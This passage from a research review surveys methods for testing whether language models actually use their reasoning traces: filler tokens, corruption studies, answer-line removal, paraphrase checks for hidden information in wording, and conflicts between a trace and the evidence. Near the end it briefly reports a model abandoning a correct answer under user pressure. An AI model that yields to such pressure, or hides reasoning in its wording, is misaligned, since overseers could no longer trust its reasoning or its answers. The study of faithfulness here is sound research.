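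For the second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In the Huhulian problem, 24% became 20%. The model then arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The tasks ranked almost the same as with early answering. Scores were higher on every task, but part of the increase may be noise, because the model wrote a new ending each time and a new ending sometimes leads to a different answer even without an inserted mistake. Having the model continue from the unedited sentence would show how often this happens.

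Both tests measure how much the answer depends on the trace, not how much the trace improves accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the trace affected the answer more than on any task except AQuA, yet it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the best continuation of a text, reasoning influenced many answers but lowered accuracy by almost five points. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand whether a control text is meant to explain why answers change or why accuracy improves.

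The paraphrase test checked whether the wording of the trace carried hidden information. A second model reworded the beginning of the trace without seeing the question, and the original model finished it. Accuracy hardly changed on almost all tasks. The test did not paraphrase whole traces because the last sentences nearly always state the answer, and a paraphrase would still state it. However, the original model wrote the ending in its own words, so any signal hidden there would have survived.

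Finally, they replaced the whole trace with filler, up to the token length of the longest of the 100 traces. Each filler token was a space followed by three full stops. This fixed a problem with the 2022 experiment, which had used short runs of dots. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and on two it fell slightly, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

Later researchers changed both the test and the conclusion. Zaman and Srivastava replace the trace with a single "..." because they found in earlier work that filler without repetition gave more reliable measurements. They count the trace as faithful if the answer changes. But a single "..." doesn't match the length of the trace, so the test is very close to deletion. A changed answer may mean that the model needed the trace's content, or only that it needed the additional tokens, which newer models do sometimes use.

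### When filler is not inert

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions that require an intermediate result. One type of question gives a system of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and asks for a value such as 3da − 79. The models had to answer at once, either directly after the question or after filler made of dots, numbers or letters. Five worked examples in the prompt contained the same filler.

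On the systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. On questions that add a number to a recalled fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. On questions that add two such facts, it rose by only three points. Gains grew with the length of the filler, then levelled off and eventually declined.

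Filler before the question gave no gain. This is a good control because the prompt has the same tokens and length as one with the filler after the question. The model reads from left to right, so only filler after the question gives it extra positions at which to process the question. The result is evidence against the idea that a longer prompt helps however it is arranged.

Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the models used what they computed at the filler tokens. They took pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and used activation patching to copy activations from one problem to the other at the filler tokens only. Across 409 pairs, this changed the answer 34.7% of the time. The new answer was usually simply wrong, but in 6.4% of cases it was the answer to the other problem, which would be very unlikely if the filler positions held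 no information about the question.

These results count against treating dots and an empty thinking field as interchangeable ways to switch off reasoning. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, scored 31% on the systems of equations when its thinking field was empty and 46% when filler followed the question. The estimated benefit of reasoning would therefore be 15 percentage points larger with the empty field as the baseline than with filler.

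Equal numbers of tokens also don't provide equal computation. When the text is fixed in advance, the model can't write down a result at one token and read it at the next. It can spread its work across more positions, but all of that work has to fit into the network's fixed stack of layers. When the model writes its own trace, it can write down an intermediate result and start from it again at the first layer. Brauer and colleagues found this difference in the model's internal states. With dots, the intermediate values appeared across the filler in much the same order of layers as when the model answered at once. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So if a real trace does better than the same number of dots, its content may be the reason, but part of that content's value is that it lets the model compute in sequence.

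The choice of filler matters too. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 17 kinds, including counting numbers, random numbers, digits of pi and lists of animals. Each kind used the same sequence for every question, so the filler could not contain information about the answer. When Qwen3-235B did four-digit multiplication, many kinds of filler lowered accuracy if the prompt had no worked examples but raised it if the prompt had ten examples containing the same filler. The kinds that worked best without examples tended to lower accuracy with ten.

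The ranking was not consistent across models or tasks either. In the ten-example setting, adding the numbers from 1 to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained about seven points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic. Qwen3-235B gained nothing on either, though every kind of filler helped it count the variables in code. On the one-fact questions in Brauer and colleagues' experiments, scrambled filler did about ten points worse than numbers or letters in their normal order, although neither version meant anything. A shuffled trace used as a control may likewise do badly both because its argument is lost and because disorder is itself disruptive.

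Some filler changes the score without affecting the model's ability at the task. Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6% of the multiplication problems correctly without filler, but close to 0% when the filler was a list of animals, fruits or colours. Baherwani and colleagues found that the model was producing long outputs instead of following the short answer format. The drop was mostly due to this change in format, so it does not show that the model needed the content of its trace.

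Extra computation does not explain every gain from filler. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, the filler still helped with multiplication problems given without worked examples, even though it could not have been computing anything about the question. They suggest that it changed how the model distributed its attention or used positions. They therefore avoid attributing the gains to extra computation alone, and a researcher using filler as a control should do the same unless a placement test or an internal measurement supports that explanation.

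### Repeating the question

Repeating a prompt can help a model. When a list of names is followed by a request for the 25th, the model processes the names before it reaches the request. If the prompt appears twice, the model can process the second list with the request already in its context.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven models by sending each prompt once or twice in a row. With reasoning off, repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and significantly reduced it in none. The threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results in 70 tests, about half of them losses. The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50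 rose from 21.33% to 97.33%. On multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, which fits the explanation.

A second copy also makes the prompt longer, so a padding control replaced it with full stops up to the same length. Accuracy did not improve, so added length alone does not explain the effect of repetition on these tasks. This result is compatible with the gains that Brauer and colleagues found from filler, although both groups tested DeepSeek V3, because the setups differed. The padded prompts included an instruction to ignore the full stops, and the tasks were mostly standard benchmarks. Brauer and colleagues put filler in the worked examples and used questions that depended on an intermediate value, which the model could compute while reading the filler.

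In *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) found no significant benefit from repeating the question. They gave five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, each question once, three times or five times on three question-answering datasets. The largest improvement was six points, for Llama-3.1 on questions without a supporting passage.

The results most likely disagree because Shaier and colleagues repeated only the question. In their main setting the passage came first, so the model had already read it when it reached the question, and another copy of the question added little. They also tried putting the question both before and after the passage, so that the model could use the question while reading the passage, but this did not help either. The task is probably part of the reason, since finding a fact in a short passage is much easier than counting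 to the 25th name. On one dataset the models already scored above 90% with one copy of the question. The study also used 500 questions per dataset, too few to reliably detect a gain of one or two percentage points.

On tasks where repetition helps, a trace that opens by restating the question may get part of its benefit from the restatement alone. This is consistent with results from Leviathan and colleagues, who found that when models were asked to think step by step, repeating the prompt produced five significant gains, one loss and 22 results with no clear difference. They attribute this to the models' habit of restating the prompt at the start of their reasoning. But reasoning also raises accuracy in other ways, which leaves less room for repetition to help, so the restatement may not be why the gain nearly disappeared. A direct test would compare the full trace with the trace minus its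 restatement and with the restatement alone, both padded to the original length.

### Matching tokens

Length here means the number of tokens the model reads. Characters and words are poor substitutes because one symbol may take one token and another two. In Brauer and colleagues' prompts, a number such as 5 took two tokens and a dot took one, so 100 numbers were about twice as long as 100 dots. Baherwani and colleagues avoided this mismatch by adjusting each sequence with the tested model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It is best to count tokens in the finished prompt because a tokenizer can merge a run of full stops into a single token.

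The match should also hold for every question separately. Models tend to write more about harder questions. If the real traces have 100 tokens for easy questions and 500 for hard ones, giving every question 300 tokens of filler makes the averages equal but adds text where the question is easy and removes it where the question is hard. With a separate match, the difference from an empty field splits into two parts:

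Y(x, trace) − Y(x, empty) = [Y(x, control) − Y(x, empty)] + [Y(x, trace) − Y(x, control)].

The first bracket is the effect of what the control text shares with the trace, such as length, and the second is the effect of what only the trace has. The two always add up to the total effect, but the size of each depends on the control, because different kinds of filler have different effects.

### Random text and masking

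Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, shows how controlling for length can change an explanation. The study concerns worked examples in the prompt, not reasoning traces, but the problem is the same. Adding examples sometimes makes a model less accurate, and one explanation is that they distort its internal representation of the question. Measuring how far the representation moves when examples are added is not enough to test this, because the examples also make the prompt five to eight times as long, and length alone moves the representation.

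Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with random tokens of the same length and measured the movement again. With h for the internal state at the point where the model answers, the movement caused by the examples is

shift = 1 − cos(h_without examples, h_with examples),

which is zero if the two states point in the same direction. Subtracting the shift caused by random text gives what Ovcharov calls the content delta. For Llama 3.3 70B, the total shift was 0.319 and random text alone produced 0.252, or 79% of it. For Granite 8B, random text produced only 14% of the shift. The abstract gives the share due to length as 40–79%, but the figures for the twelve individual models run from about 11% to 79%.

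Across the ten models with valid answers, the content delta predicted whether examples helped on a news classification task, with a rank correlation of +0.65, while the total shift did not. Models whose representations changed more because of the examples' content generally benefited more. With ten models this is only suggestive, and the correlation drops to 0.50 without Granite. Random text and real examples can also move the state in different directions, in which case subtracting one distance from the other does not give the distance due to content. Ovcharov notes that random text differs from real examples in grammar and mix of tokens as well as meaning, and suggests shuffled examples and examples with wrong labels as additional controls.

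A possible alternative to replacing the text is masking, which leaves the text in the prompt but blocks the model's attention to it. In Llama 3.3 70B, Ovcharov blocked attention from the final token to all the examples. Accuracy rose from 55.9% with the examples visible to 59.3%, compared with 58.3% for a prompt without examples. Ovcharov interprets this as evidence that the content of the examples lowered accuracy while their length raised it. However, the advantage over the prompt without examples is two of the 204 test questions.

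Masking a reasoning trace cuts the answer token off from both the words and everything the model computed at their positions, so it isn't a length control. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the missing content or the missing computation, which a length control is supposed to separate. Masking leaves the position numbers unchanged, so the question still comes as late in the sequence as before. A masked prompt therefore differs from a short prompt in position, and from a prompt with random text in whether the model can use the extra tokens. Comparing all three with the original text would separate the effects of position, usable tokens and content.

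Masking can also let information through indirectly. If only the final token is blocked from attending to the examples, the question tokens in between can still attend to them, and the final token can attend to the question tokens. To prevent this, the researcher has to block attention to the examples from every later token. The same applies to masking one sentence of a trace, since later sentences may already have used its content.

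### A repeated conclusion against real reasoning

The persuasion experiments in *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) use matched control texts to study reasoning that one model passes to another. Qwen2.5-7B first answered multiple-choice questions. For questions it got right, Hunyuan-7B, a small reasoning model, argued for a wrong answer, and Qwen answered again after seeing the argument. In some conditions, Qwen also saw the thinking that Hunyuan had written before its argument, or a substitute for that thinking. The argument stayed the same across conditions. The substitutes included two kinds of filler and a repeated conclusion, each with exactly as many tokens as the thinking it replaced.

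| Added to the argument | Qwen switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| Padding tokens | 62.3% |
| Hunyuan's real thinking | 65.8% |
| One conclusion sentence, repeated | 70.9% |

The real thinking added 19.5 percentage points. Padding added 16.0, which leaves 3.5 for everything in the thinking that padding lacks. With the repeated conclusion as the control, the remainder is −5.1 points, because repeating the conclusion with no further argument was more persuasive than the reasoning that led to it.

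Zhao and colleagues conclude that length and repetition account for much of the persuasive effect of thinking. When they varied the length of the padding, Qwen switched its answer 47.0% of the time with 20 tokens, hardly more than with none, and 67.8% with 1,000. This is good evidence that meaningless text makes Qwen switch more often, but not that length makes an argument more persuasive. The extra tokens might instead make Qwen worse at using the question, so that it relies mainly on the argument. Because the correct option was always A and the wrong one always D, filler could also push answers towards D for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Running the same filler without any argument would test this. The experiment also covers only one pair of small models, and Qwen had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning of its own.

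Content still made a difference. When the researchers inserted Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking about the same question, the rate fell to 32.4%, well below the rate with nothing added. They attribute this to reasoning that was flawed or contradicted the argument. The inserted text was not matched in length to Hunyuan's thinking, but a difference in length is unlikely to explain why the rate was lower than with no added text.

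A further control shows that repetition contributed little. Zhao and colleagues fixed the total at 362 tokens, the average length of the real thinking, and varied how many times the conclusion appeared among padding tokens. Stating it once brought the rate to about 73%, wherever the sentence stood, and stating it ten times gave between 72.6% and 74.1%. Padding without the sentence had given 55.6% at 200 tokens and 65.4% at 500. So most of the repeated text's effect beyond that of its length came from stating the conclusion once, even though the argument already supported it.

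## Stated answers and conflicts between the text and the prompt

Most reasoning traces, like the texts in the persuasion experiment, state an answer that a model could copy. For example, a trace for a word problem might end with "The answer is 24".

Stated answers are a particular problem for corruption studies, which put errors into one part of a finished trace and measure how much accuracy falls. Researchers usually infer that the model relies on the part whose corruption does the most damage. Suppose the corruption raises every number by one, so that "The answer is 24" in the last part of the trace becomes "The answer is 25". If the model then answers 25, it may have just copied that line, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the last reasoning steps matter most.

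### Questions the model can answer without the text

Corruption also tells a researcher nothing if the model never needed the text. If a model already knows the capital of France, it will probably answer correctly after a sound trace, a corrupted trace or no trace at all. The question-only control checks for this by giving the model the question without the intermediate text. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, requires that

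accuracy(question and text) − accuracy(question only) > ε,

where ε is a minimum gap chosen by the researcher, and a paired statistical test has to confirm the difference. Garcia's first set of problems, simple arithmetic comparisons, failed this test because models could answer many of them from the question alone.

The GSM8K word problems pass easily. Qwen 2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, answered 97% correctly when it had a worked solution in its context and 6% with only the question. In a separate test, it got 49% right when it wrote its own steps.

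Even when average accuracy is higher with the text than without it, many of the questions may not need the text. Qwen 2.5-32B answered 30 of 100 GSM8K problems from the question alone, so Garcia repeated one of the analyses on the other 70. Passing the control also doesn't show that the reasoning in the text matters, because a text that consisted only of "The answer is 24" would pass too.

### Removing the answer line

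To separate the answer line from the steps, Garcia took reference solutions from GSM8K and corrupted the first, middle or last third by changing numbers and swapping operations, such as plus for minus. Garcia then did the same with solutions in which a placeholder sentence replaced the final "The answer is ..." line. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B:

| Part corrupted | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
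|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Last third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

Corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 0.760 when the answer line was present, but by only 0.040 when it was absent. Most of the apparent importance of the last third therefore came from that one sentence. Without it, corrupting the middle third lowered accuracy the most, though only by 0.063.

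Garcia describes the fall from 0.760 to 0.040 as a 19-fold reduction on 300 matched problems, but the detailed results give the 0.760 for 100 problems and the 0.040 for 300. The difference is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion, but the ratio is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller loss runs from 0.008 to 0.072, which alone allows a reduction of about 11-fold to 95-fold.

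The placeholder can also affect the answers. When it was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B reversed the sign of 94 out of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence, "The calculation above gives the result.", avoided most of these reversals, but accuracy was still 27.3%, compared with 60.6% when the answer line was present. Garcia therefore looked separately at the 76 of 300 problems that the model solved in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 percentage points with the answer line and by 10.5 without it. Garcia treats this as secondary evidence because the selection depended on the results.

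Other models show the same pattern. For Qwen 2.5-14B, the loss fell from 0.17 to 0.02. For a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, it fell from 0.63 to 0.03 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen 2.5-32B answered every problem correctly without the answer line, and corrupting any third of the solution lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Garcia also wrote 60 problems whose solutions never state the answer. The early steps assign the quantities in the question to named variables, and later steps calculate with them. Corrupting the first third reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8B model, from 80.0% to 3.3%, while corrupting the last third reduced it only to 70.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. This reversal suggests that a model can use intermediate steps when it has no final answer to copy. Garcia takes it as further evidence that a corruption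 study shows where the answer is, but the first third of these solutions contains only the quantities needed to calculate the answer.

### Correct steps followed by a wrong answer

A more direct test is to make the steps and the answer line disagree. Garcia kept the correct steps and changed only the last line, so a solution whose steps lead to 24 might end with "The answer is 26". A model that follows the steps should still answer 24.

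| Model | Correct, with the right last line | Correct, with a wrong last line | Gave the wrong line's answer | Correct, question only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% | 6% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 33% | 0% | 47% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85% | 39% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% | 7.5% |
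| Qwen 2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% | 30% |

Most of the models between 3B and 8B gave the wrong line's answer on more than half of the problems, but the 32B model did so once in 100. On the 70 problems that the 32B model could not answer from the question alone, the rate was 1.4%.

The 100% figure for Qwen 2.5-7B needs caution because it comes from a version with a more strongly worded wrong line, and because Garcia counted answers such as −260 as 260, since the model often reversed signs. The figure falls to 30% if only exact matches count, though accuracy is zero under either rule. With a plainer wrong line, the same model followed it 59% of the time and answered correctly 41% of the time, while Qwen 2.5-14B followed it 6% of the time and the 32B model 1%. The rate therefore falls with size even within one format, but the larger models may also have been trained differently, and two 14B models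 from other families followed the wrong line 30% and 48% of the time.

Qwen 2.5-3B, a weak model, copied the answer line in many cases where it could have used the steps, so inability to use the steps doesn't fully explain the copying. When Garcia gave it 200 solutions without the answer line, it answered 58% correctly. When the same solutions ended in a strongly worded wrong answer, it gave that answer 87% of the time. Garcia also added a wrong last line to 147 correct solutions that the model had written itself, and it followed that line 69% of the time.

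Another experiment combined correct or corrupted steps with a correct or wrong answer line. The accuracies for Qwen 2.5-3B were:

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

Garcia emphasises that corrupting the steps lowers accuracy by only five percentage points when the answer line is correct, but a correct line leaves the steps very little to contribute. When the line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy from 2% to 40%. In Qwen3-8B, correct steps similarly add about one point when the line is correct and 31 points when it is wrong. The answer line has the larger effect in both models, but the steps also affect the answer.

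These results don't show that the model had settled on an answer before it began reasoning. When Garcia interrupted Qwen 2.5-3B after the first step of its own trace and asked for an answer, the model was right only 2% of the time, compared with 56% after the full trace. Garcia concludes that models work towards the answer while writing but rely mainly on the stated answer when reading a finished text.

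The position of the wrong answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B gave that answer 59% of the time when it was the last step of the solution, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a "Context:" line before the question. When Garcia instead replaced the wrong last line with a sentence that contained no answer, the rate fell to zero. Garcia concludes that the content of the line matters and its position doesn't, but the rate would have fallen to about zero in any case, because a model would almost never give a particular wrong answer that it hasn't been shown. Together, the two tests suggest that the model needs to see the wrong answer and is much more likely to use it at the end of the solution.

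### A protocol for corruption studies

Garcia recommends confirming that the model does better with the text than with the question alone, recording where the text states the answer, and corrupting the first, middle and last parts separately. If the texts contain an answer line, Garcia also recommends repeating the corruption without it to see whether the same part is still the most sensitive.

To show why this matters, Garcia compares the results from Qwen 2.5-3B with the conclusion one would draw from a standard corruption study, citing Lanham and colleagues. Their test of inserted mistakes is only loosely comparable, because the model in that test continued from the mistake and wrote its own ending. The confound is most serious when a researcher supplies a finished text and the model only has to answer.

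It can be difficult to record where a text states the answer, because the answer may appear more than once. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, for two models trained on reasoning written without sight of the answer, the correct answer appeared in the first fifth of about 36% of their traces on MATH problems. Some of these appearances may be coincidences, since a short number such as 2 can appear in a trace for other reasons. Still, deleting the last line would leave many early statements of the answer in place. Even in Garcia's solutions, the last calculation might read "12 × 2 = 24" after the answer line is deleted.

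The detection method therefore has to suit the task. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses text patterns to find statements of the answer in mathematical traces, and a language model to find them in multiple-choice traces. It then calculates a second score for how useful partial traces are to another model, excluding partial traces that already reveal the answer. In logic puzzles where the answer is a grid, a trace can reveal the answer one cell at a time, so *Reasoning that Travels* also records when each correct cell first appears.

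Garcia's results come mostly from solutions with an explicit answer line and from open-weight models of 3B to 32B parameters, always with the most probable token chosen at each step. Garcia used one method of corruption and did not test models above 100B. The effect nearly disappeared in the 32B model, so the largest current models may not copy answer lines in the same way. The protocol would show whether they do.

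### When removing the answer changes little

Other experiments seem to contradict Garcia's. For *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had one model write a reasoning trace, put the trace into an answering model's context, and then altered the trace's text. They used eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 1,500 questions per condition on the main multiple-choice datasets.

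In one of these pairings, Wang and Wei automatically removed every sentence that declared an answer, such as "therefore the answer is C", which cut roughly 3–11% of the words. Accuracy did not change detectably on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, or on MedQA, which uses medical exam questions. It changed by about half a percentage point on the logic questions of LogiQA. Wang and Wei also cut progressively more text from the end of the traces. Accuracy declined steadily, so useful information was spread through the trace. If a final conclusion had supplied most of the benefit, accuracy should have dropped sharply once they cut it.

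The order of the sentences hardly mattered either. In another pairing, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 49.9% with the question alone, 84.2% with the full trace and 83.5% with its sentences shuffled. Shuffling all the words reduced accuracy to 69.6%, and shuffling blocks of three words reduced it to 78.3%. Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length barely raised accuracy above the question alone. Wang and Wei conclude that the answering model benefits mainly from the trace's words and short phrases, and depends little on the overall order of the argument.

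The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Wang and Wei removed correct answers, while Garcia's largest effects came from inserting wrong ones. When Garcia replaced only the answer line and kept the steps, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B also changed little, from 97.0% to 96.0%. If the steps and the answer line both give 24, either may be enough, so removing one has little effect. If the line is changed to 26, the two conflict, and the model's output can match only one of them. A wrong stated answer can therefore determine the output even when removing a correct one would have little effect. This explanation doesn't cover Garcia's 7B model, whose accuracy fell by more than half without the answer line.

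The tasks also differ. Wang and Wei removed answer statements from traces for multiple-choice questions, where a trace often compares the options. After "therefore the answer is C" is removed, the trace may still include a statement that only option C fits the symptoms. The models could also answer many of these questions without the trace. In the pairing used for the removal test, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 58.3% with the question alone and 84.3% with the trace, whereas Garcia's 3B model went from 6% to 97% on GSM8K. Changes to the trace therefore have less room to affect the answer on MMLU-Pro.

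Wang and Wei ran one test closer to Garcia's conflict. They replaced words copied from the correct option with words from a wrong one, and the answering model chose that wrong option only about 6–8% of the time. But this changed words throughout the trace and did not add an explicit wrong conclusion. To tell whether the models or the materials explain the difference, a researcher would have to add wrong answer lines to Wang and Wei's traces, or test the newer models on Garcia's solutions with the answer lines removed.

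### When the trace disagrees with the evidence

In Garcia's test, both sides of the conflict are inside the intermediate text. A model may also have to choose between that text and another part of the prompt, for example when an assistant reasons about a document and then receives a corrected version. The intermediate text still supports the old answer, but the corrected document supports a new one.

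Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, study this with a crossed design. They use questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages. For each question, they prepare the original evidence, E₀, and an edited version, E₁, that replaces the correct answer with another of the same type. In one example, they change the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. They keep a pair only if a second model finds the intended answer in each version, which leaves 683 pairs for HotpotQA and 417 for MuSiQue.

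The tested model then writes a trace from each version (r₀ and r₁) and answers from all four pairings of evidence and trace. When the evidence and trace come from the same version, they support the same answer. In the two crossed pairings, E₀ with r₁ and E₁ with r₀, they support different answers, so the model's answer shows which one it followed. Li and colleagues kept only pairs in which each trace stated its own answer and did not mention the other, because a trace that names both would make the result ambiguous.

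Controlled Prompt Ablation compares two ways of asking for the final answer. Under continuation, the model receives the question and the evidence, followed by the stored trace inside its own thinking block, and immediately writes a short answer. In a separate call, thinking is switched off and the model receives a new request with the question, the trace as ordinary user text, and the evidence, in that order.

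The table gives each method's trace contribution and evidence-following. Trace contribution is how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses without the trace, in cases where the trace and evidence agree. Evidence-following is how often the model gives the answer supported by the current evidence when the trace and evidence disagree.

| Dataset and model | Trace contribution, continuation | Trace contribution, separate call | Evidence-following, continuation | Evidence-following, separate call |
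|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

For gpt-oss-20b on HotpotQA, deleting the trace lowers the score by 4.7 points under either method, so a deletion test would show no difference between them. But with the same traces and evidence, the model follows the current evidence in 24.0% of conflicts under continuation and 78.0% in a separate call.

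Li and colleagues therefore distinguish between using a trace and deferring to it. A model uses a trace if having it changes the model's answers or makes them more accurate. It defers to the trace if it gives the trace's answer when other evidence contradicts that answer. For example, a person might use a colleague's notes to find the right page in a report but trust the report when the two disagree. Deleting the notes would show that they were useful, but only a disagreement would show which source the person trusts more.

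The trace contributions under continuation and in a separate call are also similar on harder versions of the task, where the trace can add more. With only the relevant passages in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b was already about 92% accurate on HotpotQA without the trace, so no trace could have added much, and this alone could explain the similarity there. When Li and colleagues put the irrelevant passages back into the MuSiQue prompts, the trace added 38.1 points for gpt-oss-20b under continuation and 36.5 in a separate call, while evidence-following was 7.0% and 41.3%, respectively.

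The model's prior knowledge can also influence the result. Under continuation, gpt-oss-20b followed the trace in 77.1% of HotpotQA conflicts when the trace gave the original, true answer, and in 61.7% when it gave the invented one. Prior knowledge may explain this difference, but so may hints of the original answer left in the edited passages. The crossed design includes both directions, so Li and colleagues could check that the separate call increased evidence-following in each.

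### Order, role and instruction

Continuation and the separate call differ in three ways. Under continuation, the trace comes last, it has the role of the model's own thinking, and the original instruction to reason stays in place. In a separate call, the evidence comes last, the trace is part of the user's message, and a new instruction asks for a short answer. To isolate the effect of order, Li and colleagues kept the separate call but moved the evidence before the trace. Evidence-following on HotpotQA was then:

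| Model | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 28.8% | 60.1% |

The last two columns differ only in order. Putting the trace last lowered evidence-following by 36.4 points for Gemma4-E4B and 31.3 for Qwen3-14B, which is most of the gap between the two methods. For gpt-oss-20b, the order changed the result by only 7.2 points. The other 46.8 points of that model's gap come from changing the trace's role and the instruction together, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Testing the new instruction with the trace kept in the thinking block would separate them.

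When Li and colleagues labelled the trace in the user's message as the model's own earlier reasoning, evidence-following rose by 3.2 to 7.7 points across models and datasets, so the label did not make the models defer more to the trace. If the role of the trace does matter for gpt-oss-20b, the reason is probably not that the model defers more to text presented as its own.

An explicit warning did not help either. Li and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to check the trace against the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed. Under continuation, evidence-following on HotpotQA was 12.9% with this instruction and 14.1% without it. The instruction came before the evidence and the trace, and the model had to answer as soon as the trace ended, so it could not write out a check. When it could reason again from the current evidence, with the old trace included as notes that might be wrong, it followed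 the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts. This roughly doubled the generated text. It also changes the experiment, because the answer now follows a new trace that the model wrote with access to the current evidence.

The methods also differ when traces are wrong for ordinary reasons. Li and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b write traces from irrelevant passages, then gave it the relevant ones when it answered. Of 1,578 HotpotQA questions that it had failed under both methods, it now answered 4.1% correctly under continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. When they replaced the trace with one written from the relevant passages, it answered almost exactly half correctly under either method. The choice of method therefore matters mainly while the misleading trace is still in the context.

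### How much of the trace is just its conclusion?

Since every trace in the crossed conflicts states an answer, a model that gives the trace's answer may only be copying its conclusion. Li and colleagues did not repeat the conflicts without the final line, but they did divide ordinary traces into the final line and everything before it. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the correct one for two Qwen3 models:

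| Text given with the full evidence | Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 29.9% | 53.1% |
| Final line only | 30.0% | 52.2% |
| Everything except the final line | 21.4% | 50.2% |
| No trace | 18.2% | 43.7% |

In both cases the final line alone works about as well as the whole trace, but the rest of the trace also helps. Without its final line, the trace still gives Qwen3-14B 6.5 of the 9.4 points that the whole trace adds on HotpotQA, but gives Qwen3-4B only 3.2 of 11.7 on MuSiQue. The larger model can apparently get much of the same benefit from either part on HotpotQA, so the final line would look more important in a test that keeps only that line than in a test that removes only that line.

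Li and colleagues also replaced the correct answer wherever it appeared in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage, leaving the full evidence in the prompt. Across four Qwen3 models, 39.9% to 63.6% of previously correct answers became wrong, and the models answered with the inserted title in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases. When the step most similar to the supporting evidence was deleted instead, only 5.4% to 16.3% became wrong. Wang and Wei's answering model followed swapped words much less often, perhaps because it had a fixed list of options and their swap left more of the argument unchanged.

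These results are for short factual answers, artificial edits and mostly small or medium-sized models. Li and colleagues also tested a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only with separate calls. It followed the current evidence in 58.4% of HotpotQA conflicts, less often than gpt-oss-20b did in the same arrangement, so a larger model won't necessarily prioritize the evidence.

A stated answer elsewhere in the prompt can also override a correct trace. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which a model's trace reaches the correct option but its reply gives a wrong one after pressure from a user. The harm was concentrated in rounds where the user named a specific wrong letter. In 84% of the cases, the correct letter was still the most probable one immediately after the trace, so the error arose as the model wrote its reply. A researcher who measured only the probabilities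 at that point would miss these errors and conclude that the model had followed its trace.

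## Edited text and text the model would have written

Garcia changed the last line of a correct solution from 24 to 26, which made the solution contradict itself. A model would rarely write such a text, so its response to one may be weak evidence of how it uses its own reasoning. The same worry applies to filler, shuffled words and most other edits that researchers make by hand or by program.

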